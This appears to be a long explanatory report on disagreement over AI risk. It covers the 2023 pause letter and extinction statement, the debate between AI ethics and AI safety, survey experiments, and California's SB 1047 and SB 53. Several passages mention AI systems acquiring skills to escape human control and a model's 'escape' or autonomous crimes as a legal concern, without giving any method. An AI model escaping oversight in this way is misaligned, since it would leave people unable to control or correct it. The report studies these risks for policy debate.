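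According to the conclusion, technical solutions need robust policies to back them up, and treating AI progress as a race between global powers is in no country's interest. But the conclusion doesn't name a specific law, so the fact that an OpenAI employee contributed is no evidence that OpenAI supports one.

The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, covers much more ground and brings together people who disagree more sharply. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who rejects estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy, and Thomas Dietterich, who objected to AI Impacts' survey questions. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated experts to an advisory panel.

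Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and they state in a disclaimer that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government. They write that "contributors differ on some points" but share a belief in constructive scientific discussion. The report therefore doesn't show that Narayanan and Hinton now agree about extinction.

According to the summary, today's AI systems aren't capable enough to cause loss of control, meaning scenarios in which they operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. But they are getting better at skills that would help them escape control, such as working autonomously. Someone who expects disaster and someone who doesn't could both accept this, since it gives no probability or date. A news report that quoted only one of these claims would make the document sound either reassuring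 or alarming. The evidence dates from before December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

The full text discusses the disagreement more openly. It cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It also presents both sides of the debate about jobs, in which some economists expect new work to replace the old and others fear large falls in employment and wages.

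Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Frontier-risk advocates and their critics can both accept that description, because it leaves open which mistake would be worse.

### Points of agreement and division

| Level of agreement | Point | Evidence |
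|---|---|---|
| Wide | Companies should assess and test powerful models before release. | 98% support among GovAI's respondents |
| Wide | Developers and governments have the main responsibility for reducing the risks. | Ratings for most of the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Partial | AI-enabled human takeover deserves more effort. | 43 of 59 summit attendees, largely from one cluster |
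| Partial | Crossing a limit set by a third party should halt a company's work. | 51–78% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought this would be effective |
| Open division | How likely an existential catastrophe is | Summit estimates from 5% to 95% |
| Open division | Whether misaligned takeover needs more effort or less | Summit attendees split by when they expect AGI |
| Open division | Whether open release of powerful models makes people safer | Opposing views in *Big Picture AI Safety* |
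| Open division | Whether to slow or pause frontier AI | Three interviewees for and one against in *Big Picture AI Safety*; not an option in the summit survey |

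## The two open letters of 2023

In March 2023, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The two texts called for different things, their signatories only partly overlapped, and some signatories disagreed with much of what they had signed. Commentators nevertheless often treated the texts as the programme of one camp, with AI ethics researchers as its opponents.

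### What each text asked for

The March letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. The institute called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies didn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It proposed that companies and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would oversee. The institute said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

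It also called for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic content, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

The letter's central questions are whether we should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the body of the letter. The first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on existential risk, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models.

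The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It names no policy, probability, date or cause. The center, also a non-profit, said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to open up discussion. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war. The release also said that people must address the harm AI is already doing.

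### Who signed

The organisers' lists of prominent signatories overlap, but only partly.

| On both lists | On the March list only | On the May list only |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Elon Musk | Geoffrey Hinton |
| Stuart Russell | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | Sam Altman, OpenAI |
| Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute | Gary Marcus | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind |
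| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | Daron Acemoglu, economist | Dario Amodei, Anthropic |

These lists are incomplete, so a missing name doesn't prove that someone refused. But the absence of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei from the March list is easy to explain. Their companies would have had to stop training their next models, whereas the May sentence committed them to nothing. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed the sentence when it came out, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Meta's other leaders had not signed it either.

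Positions could also change after the 2023 letters. Hinton did not sign the March letter, but in 2025 he joined Bengio in calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

### What they thought they were signing

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the March letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line".

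Some signatories in the sample wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, while others wanted to alert regulators or the public. All of them thought development was going too fast, but their reasons included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses, the environment and the concentration of power, which are standard topics in AI ethics. The sample is too small to show how common each view was among the 27,565 people who had signed by 5 May, but it does show that signing didn't necessarily mean agreeing with the whole letter. The Future of Life Institute had already conceded this within days, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

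The May sentence is only 22 words long, but its signatories read it differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and was surprised by the headlines about extinction that followed. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he didn't think AI could wipe out humanity. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He admitted he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

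Other signatories thought catastrophe likely. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, collects some of these signatories' estimates from 2023. Hendrycks, whose organisation published the sentence, put his p(doom) above 80 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo put his at 70 per cent and thought anyone below about 20 per cent, which would include his fellow signatory Schneier, was being "very unreasonable".

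In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan pressed the signatories to be more precise. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives who signed should shut down their data centres at once. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict. If so, they argued, more urgent risks deserved more weight.

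Schneier agreed with them, but the dilemma leaves out some positions. An executive might think that the danger is close and that closing one company would only help its rivals. Someone else might expect the danger in 15 years and think preparing for it will take that long.

### The objections from AI ethics

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* responded to the March letter on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing the exploitation of workers. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, objected that the letter's priorities served supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had published it.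 "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

These critics argued that talk of extinction takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. They also argued that it flatters AI companies by making their products sound very powerful.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature, argued that the image of an all-powerful AI makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that this image lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

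The charge of flattery fits the May sentence better than the March letter. The Future of Life Institute described AI models as "ever more powerful digital minds", which is good publicity for their makers, but it also wanted those makers to stop work. Executives could sign the May sentence without giving anything up. But a warning can benefit a company and still be true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the distraction argument, also questions whether the warnings brought in investment. The success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm.

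The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the March letter, replied to Nature in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and says the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the human species should be no higher. He concludes that people who want to set the risk aside have the heavier burden of proof, and he thinks Nature's editors didn't come close to meeting it.

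This is a strong reply to outright dismissal, but a weaker one to someone who accepts that the risk deserves study and asks how much money it should get. Price also relies on experts' estimates being far from tiny, and Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that anyone has good grounds for such estimates. Price thinks society should deal with both kinds of risk, since the same institutions will have to regulate both.

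### Three factions with overlapping members

In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (September 2023), Schneier divides participants in the debate into "doomsayers", who fear extinction in the far future, "reformers", who care about present harms such as racist policing, and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. He names Hinton and Bengio as doomsayers and calls that faction "the A.I. safety people".

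The map describes the debate better than a simple contest between fear and optimism would, but it doesn't match who signed the letters. Altman appears among the warriors and Schneier's sympathies are clearly with the reformers, yet both had signed the same sentence as Hinton and Bengio four months earlier. The Center for AI Safety's longer list of signatories includes the head of Google's centre for responsible AI and the AI ethics lead at Google Photos. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed the March letter.

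Schneier also writes that doomsayers focus on the far-off future. But the signatories of the March letter wanted action before anyone trained the next model. He discredits the group partly by association, mentioning the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and Musk's reported views on who should have children, neither of which has any bearing on whether Bengio is right.

### The "false binary"

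*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the supposed conflict between AI ethics and AI safety. It describes a stereotype of each side, capitalising the names Ethics and Alignment to show that these are caricatures.

| | Stereotype of Ethics | Stereotype of Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Bias, inequality, mistreatment of workers, environmental damage | Extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
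| Source of the problem | Prejudice and unequal social structures | A technical failure to specify or control an AI's goals |
| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified hype | Justified |
| Developers' control over what happens | High, so they should answer for it | Limited by competition and geopolitics |
| Effective altruism | Rejects it | Takes its motivation from it |

Even the usual names for the two concerns are misleading. Bias will be around for the foreseeable future, so "short-term" is the wrong label for it, and "long-term" may be wrong for loss of control, which could cause serious harm within a decade. If "safety" refers only to extinction, it also excludes the harm a biased police system does to the people it leads officers to arrest.

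Bristow and colleagues think the two communities do differ in some respects, most deeply over how likely people are to build autonomous systems they can't control. People in the Alignment community generally expect this to become possible if development continues, while those in Ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, money and good faith. For example, people who see almost no chance of a rogue AI will naturally question the motives of well-paid executives who keep raising it.

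Alignment and ethics researchers also differ in their values. Alignment researchers mainly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear most of the burdens. The two groups also come from different academic traditions and often haven't talked to each other much.

The two sides still agree that companies don't take responsible AI seriously enough, that competition pushes developers to be careless, that governments need to regulate, and that bad design choices made now will be hard to reverse. Many people fit neither side, including open-source developers, security professionals and people in poorer countries. IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse*, a 2023 scorecard of 22 prominent experts, found nothing close to a consensus on how near artificial general intelligence is or how much havoc AI could cause.

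Bristow and colleagues partly agree with the ethics researchers on the charge of flattery. They write that talk of existential risk helps companies attract publicity, recruits and investment, and may help them secure rules that shut out smaller rivals. Well-meaning academics can therefore promote corporate interests without intending to.

Their account has two weaknesses. They withhold some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every description of what each side has said. And the "actual" differences they list are still differences between Ethics and Alignment, some of them close to the stereotypes. Their account mostly shows that the two clusters are loose and overlapping, not that they don't exist.

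### Policies both sides could support

Arnold and Toner (2024) argue in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that while "doomers" and "ethicists" attack each other, technology companies and investors are winning in Washington. These opponents of regulation don't always distinguish between the two groups. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, for example, listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy".

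Arnold and Toner identify six policies that each side could support for its own reasons:

- more AI expertise and capacity in government;
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are;
- independent audits;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with powers to investigate;
- disclosure of information such as training data and test results;
- clear legal liability for harm.

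An auditor could check an AI system for both racial bias and the ability to help build weapons, so people can support audits without deciding which matters more. The March letter had already called for three of the six (capable regulators, audits and liability), and the *Stochastic Parrots* group wanted transparency. So even during their most bitter exchange, the two sides were closer on policy than either admitted.

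It is less certain that unity would have changed much in Congress. Arnold and Toner point to dozens of bills that made little progress, but well-funded lobbying could have stopped them even if the two sides had worked together.

### Testing the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge that these narratives distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

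The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. The control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

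The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in third study |
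|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the +0.18 was the only figure in the table that met it. The larger third study found no fall in perceived impact. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a true effect of −0.42. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

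This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But the critics were mostly worried about institutions, and a rating scale doesn't force anyone to choose between the two concerns. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million a year on AI bias and $2 million on extinction risk. After reading the May sentence, its directors worry more about extinction and no less about bias, and they split the $10 million equally. A survey of the directors would find no distraction, but researchers working on bias would have lost $3 million. If the directors had doubled the budget before splitting it, those researchers would have gained $2 million.

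The same goes for legislators, who have limited hearings and staff. To find out whether the letters took money or time away from AI ethics, someone would need to compare grants, hearings and bills before and after 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the letters. Reading five headlines for a few minutes can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, also treats the questions about funding and regulators' attention as open.

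Price notes that existential risk reached the agenda in the White House and Downing Street in 2023. The UK's House of Lords, however, called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### The May sentence at Harvard

In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares asked an audience at Harvard about the May sentence, and they described the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction, then Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and the audience for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed anonymous surveys before and after.

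| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the May sentence | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed with it | 73% | 85% |
| Median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |

For the probability question, people were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Most people kept the same estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much.

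The study had no control group, and one of its two authors was the speaker whose case the audience had come to hear. People who have just listened to an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The audience was also unusual to begin with. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and in a 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did.

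The answers from before the talk are more useful, because they show that a person's agreement with the sentence is weak evidence of their forecast. Of the audience, 93 per cent agreed with it and 43 per cent put the risk below 40 per cent, so at least 36 per cent must have done both.

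## California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Unlike the open letters of 2023, the bill had thresholds, deadlines and penalties, so anyone could check most claims about it against the text. But legislators amended the bill at least nine times, and a claim that was fair in April could be false by August, so anyone checking a claim needed the version it described.

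Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement. Economic Security California Action presented the bill as a way to hold big technology companies to account.

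### What the bill required

The final version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if this took at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million.

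Developers had to guard against four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does things that would be crimes if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

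Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan describing how the model would be tested and when it would be shut down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had to publish redacted versions of the plan and the audit, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. They could not silence or punish employees who took concerns about critical harms to the authorities, even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. The bill did not require a licence to train or release a model.

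The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

| | 16 April | 3 July | Final text, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million | Same as July |
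| Fine-tuned models covered | No separate rule | At least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations | Same, and over $10 million |
| Executive's declaration | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown | All copies in the possession "of a person" | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |

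Wiener announced many of the final changes in mid-August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought these changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass. But the final bill was also stricter in some ways than the July text, which would have delayed audits until 2028 and did not require developers to publish their safety plans.

### The jail claim

In June Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter warning that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The claim was false. The bill then required a senior executive to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means swearing to something one knows is untrue, which does not include failing to foresee misuse. Wiener (2024),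 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim a scare tactic and pointed out that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) had made the milder claim that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on start-ups and their founders. In its reply to Wiener on 2 August, the firm argued that executives would have to swear to vague judgements, such as the size of the harms a model "may reasonably cause or enable", and might face prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. The firm exaggerated the risk of prosecution, since it acknowledged that perjury requires knowledge of the facts. But its objection to the drafting was reasonable, because executives who must swear to a forecast will probably ask lawyers to list every conceivable risk, which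 would make the certificates less informative.

The August amendments removed the perjury clause, so the jail claim was out of date from then on. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin says the amended bill created no new criminal liability, though existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply.

### Open models and the "kill switch"

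Open models, usually called "open source" in the debate, are models that anyone can download and modify. On 6 August, Li (2024) wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that a compulsory "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers wouldn't build on software that someone else could turn off. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made the same argument the next day in a letter to Wiener.

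The worry that developers would have to shut down copies of a model outside their control was reasonable in April. The California Legislature's April text defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy of the model on computers in the possession "of a person", which could have meant any person. By the time Li wrote, the rule was narrower. The July text required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" and any derivatives they controlled. Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the words about control applied only to derivatives. But the same text defined an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so the rule did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer, which the developer did not control. Li's claim was therefore wrong on the most natural reading, although Wiener was also wrong to say that earlier amendments had made the point "crystal clear". The August amendments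 made it clear by limiting the whole rule to what the developer controls.

The bill's opponents had a much stronger objection about liability for models that other people modify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), supported the bill but conceded the difficulty. The original developer would remain responsible for a covered model's safety if someone else fine-tuned it using fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to make a model count as covered. Yet OpenAI had said its models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion, or 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after other people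 had modified it so much.

The final text eased this problem in two ways. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and it held them responsible only for harms that their model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explains that the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. A developer could still worry about liability if an attacker cheaply removed its model's safeguards and the model then helped cause harm. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open code can't realistically track the changes people make to it.

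Bengio (2024), replying to Li in Fortune, accepted that compliance would be demanding for open models much more advanced than those available then, and thought it should be. He gave the example of an open model that its developer could no longer recall and that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material. He argued that the public should decide how much of this risk to accept.

SB 1047 would not have ended open-source AI, despite claims that it would. The bill did not restrict smaller open models, and it allowed the release of large ones. It is fairer to say that it would have discouraged companies from openly releasing their very largest models, which some supporters would have counted as a benefit.

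### Start-ups

Li wrote that the bill would harm "little tech", and Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz said it would burden start-ups. Wiener replied that it didn't apply to start-ups.

The critics were right to worry in April, when the bill had no cost threshold and covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations in 2024. As training became cheaper, small companies would eventually have reached that level. Wiener later added the $100 million threshold, partly to protect those companies.

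Andreessen Horowitz argued in an August letter that the threshold offered no real protection, but the firm made two mistakes. It said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But most duties applied only to "developers", and a person who fine-tuned a covered model became one only after using 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would cost $30 million if 10²⁶ cost $100 million. The firm also warned that three existing models already exceeded the limit of 3 × 10²⁵. That limit applied only to the computing power used to fine-tune a covered model, whereas the three had used that much in total, and none had used more than 10²⁶.

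Its better argument was that some start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models. The bill had no exemption for start-ups, so it would have covered any that spent over $100 million on computing power for a single model. The Los Angeles Times was still calling OpenAI and Anthropic start-ups that August. Wiener's statement was true only of start-ups in the ordinary sense of small, new companies.

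Wiener's letter of 1 July also understated the liability. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the bill's text at that date, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, whether or not it had harmed anyone. The August amendments still did not require a catastrophe, but they limited those penalties to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

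The bill might still have hurt small companies indirectly. Lofgren (2024) pointed out that many of them depend on models that larger companies release openly. If liability made the larger companies more cautious about releasing models, a start-up that had no obligations under the bill could lose the model its product relied on.

### "Science fiction"

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the education company Coursera, urged Newsom in TIME not to give in to "fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms". After the veto, Ng wrote that people were using "science fiction narratives" about superintelligence to pass bad laws. Reason made a similar charge in the headline *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. The blog From the New World called the Center for AI Safety "Doomer-backed" and the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence". Lofgren objected in milder terms that the bill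 prioritised "hypothetical existential risks" over misinformation, discrimination and other harms that people could already observe.

The bill's list of harms includes disasters on a regional scale, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage, and doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers", but that the bill did not focus on "Terminator" scenarios. He cited biosecurity experts who thought AI would soon be able to help create new pathogens. He also listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects including deepfakes, election deception and automated decisions. Lofgren and Li were right that SB 1047 did little about such harms, but legislators were addressing them in separate bills.

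The charge was exaggerated but had some basis. The bill covered crimes by AI systems that act with little supervision, and it counted the "escape" of a model as a safety incident. Both ideas are common in arguments about misaligned takeover. One of the bill's sponsors was closely tied to the extinction statement. The Assembly committee quoted that statement and the 2023 pause letter at length, and recommended the bill as a framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Extinction was plainly one reason some people wanted the bill, even if Wiener could say it was not the bill's focus.

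Lofgren had a stronger case when she said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Wiener's evidence was mostly expert testimony about where the technology was heading. Someone who thinks the state should act only on demonstrated harm could reasonably oppose the bill for that reason, without thinking its supporters had confused films with reality.

### Standards, uses and state lines

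Critics also complained that developers couldn't tell what the bill expected of them. The July text required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and its definition said only that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. The final text instead required "reasonable care", a standard courts apply in ordinary negligence cases, and added four factors for judging it, including how a developer's precautions compared with those of its peers. But no court had applied that standard to a frontier model, and experts had not agreed on tests for dangerous capabilities.

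Lofgren wrote in August that the bill would make developers follow official guidance that didn't yet exist. The April text did require them to implement such guidance, but by August the bill only required them to consider it.

Some early complaints about the bill's drafting were correct. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers could earn an exemption only by showing that a model would not be dangerous before they trained it, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption.

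Ng and Li disagreed with the bill's basic approach. Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful applications, not the technology. A law about applications works well when the user is easy to find and has something to lose, such as an employer whose hiring software discriminates, but works badly against someone secretly making a biological weapon, who is already breaking the law and doesn't expect to be caught. The developer may be the only party that can prevent that kind of harm. The bill's approach also had a drawback, since it would have applied the same duties to a large model whether its customers used it for virology or for recipes.

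Opponents also objected that different states might pass conflicting laws. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, such as the spread of biological weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. Bengio said that he too would prefer federal rules, but that Congress was gridlocked. A state law may well be worse than a good national law but better than no law at all, and Congress was not close to passing a national one in 2024.

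### Who took which side

| | Position on SB 1047 | View of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Supported it | Signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| Yoshua Bengio | Supported it | Signed the statement |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Its chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Its chief executive signed |
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed it | Stresses present harms |
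| Andrew Ng | Opposed it | Dismisses it as science fiction |
| Yann LeCun | Opposed it | Dismisses it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Its co-founder listed "existential risk" among his enemies |
| Y Combinator | Opposed it | Its letter concerned liability and costs |

People's positions on SB 1047 didn't match their beliefs about extinction, though Wiener encouraged the idea of two camps by comparing the sides to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story* (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman had signed the same statement on extinction risk as Hinton and Bengio, but OpenAI opposed the bill they supported. Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed, asked for amendments in July. In August it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

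Li and Lofgren both said they wanted AI regulation, while some of the bill's supporters cared mainly about corporate power. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) described its defeat as a loss for efforts to hold big technology companies accountable.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

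In his veto message, Governor Newsom rejected several of the other arguments against the bill. He said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, disagreed with those who thought there was "no problem here to solve", and accepted that a California-only law might be justified. He didn't mention jail, kill switches, open-source software or doomers.

Newsom's two main complaints are hard to satisfy together. A bill that also covered smaller models would have reached the start-ups that other opponents wanted to protect. Wiener objected that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The complaints are consistent if Newsom wanted rules based on how people use AI, but such rules would do little about the weapons and cyberattacks that he agreed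 were worth preventing.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to propose a policy for frontier models. Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model exceeds 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Those whose model exceeds 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million a year |
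| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Compulsory shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10–30% of the cost of computing power | $1 million per violation |

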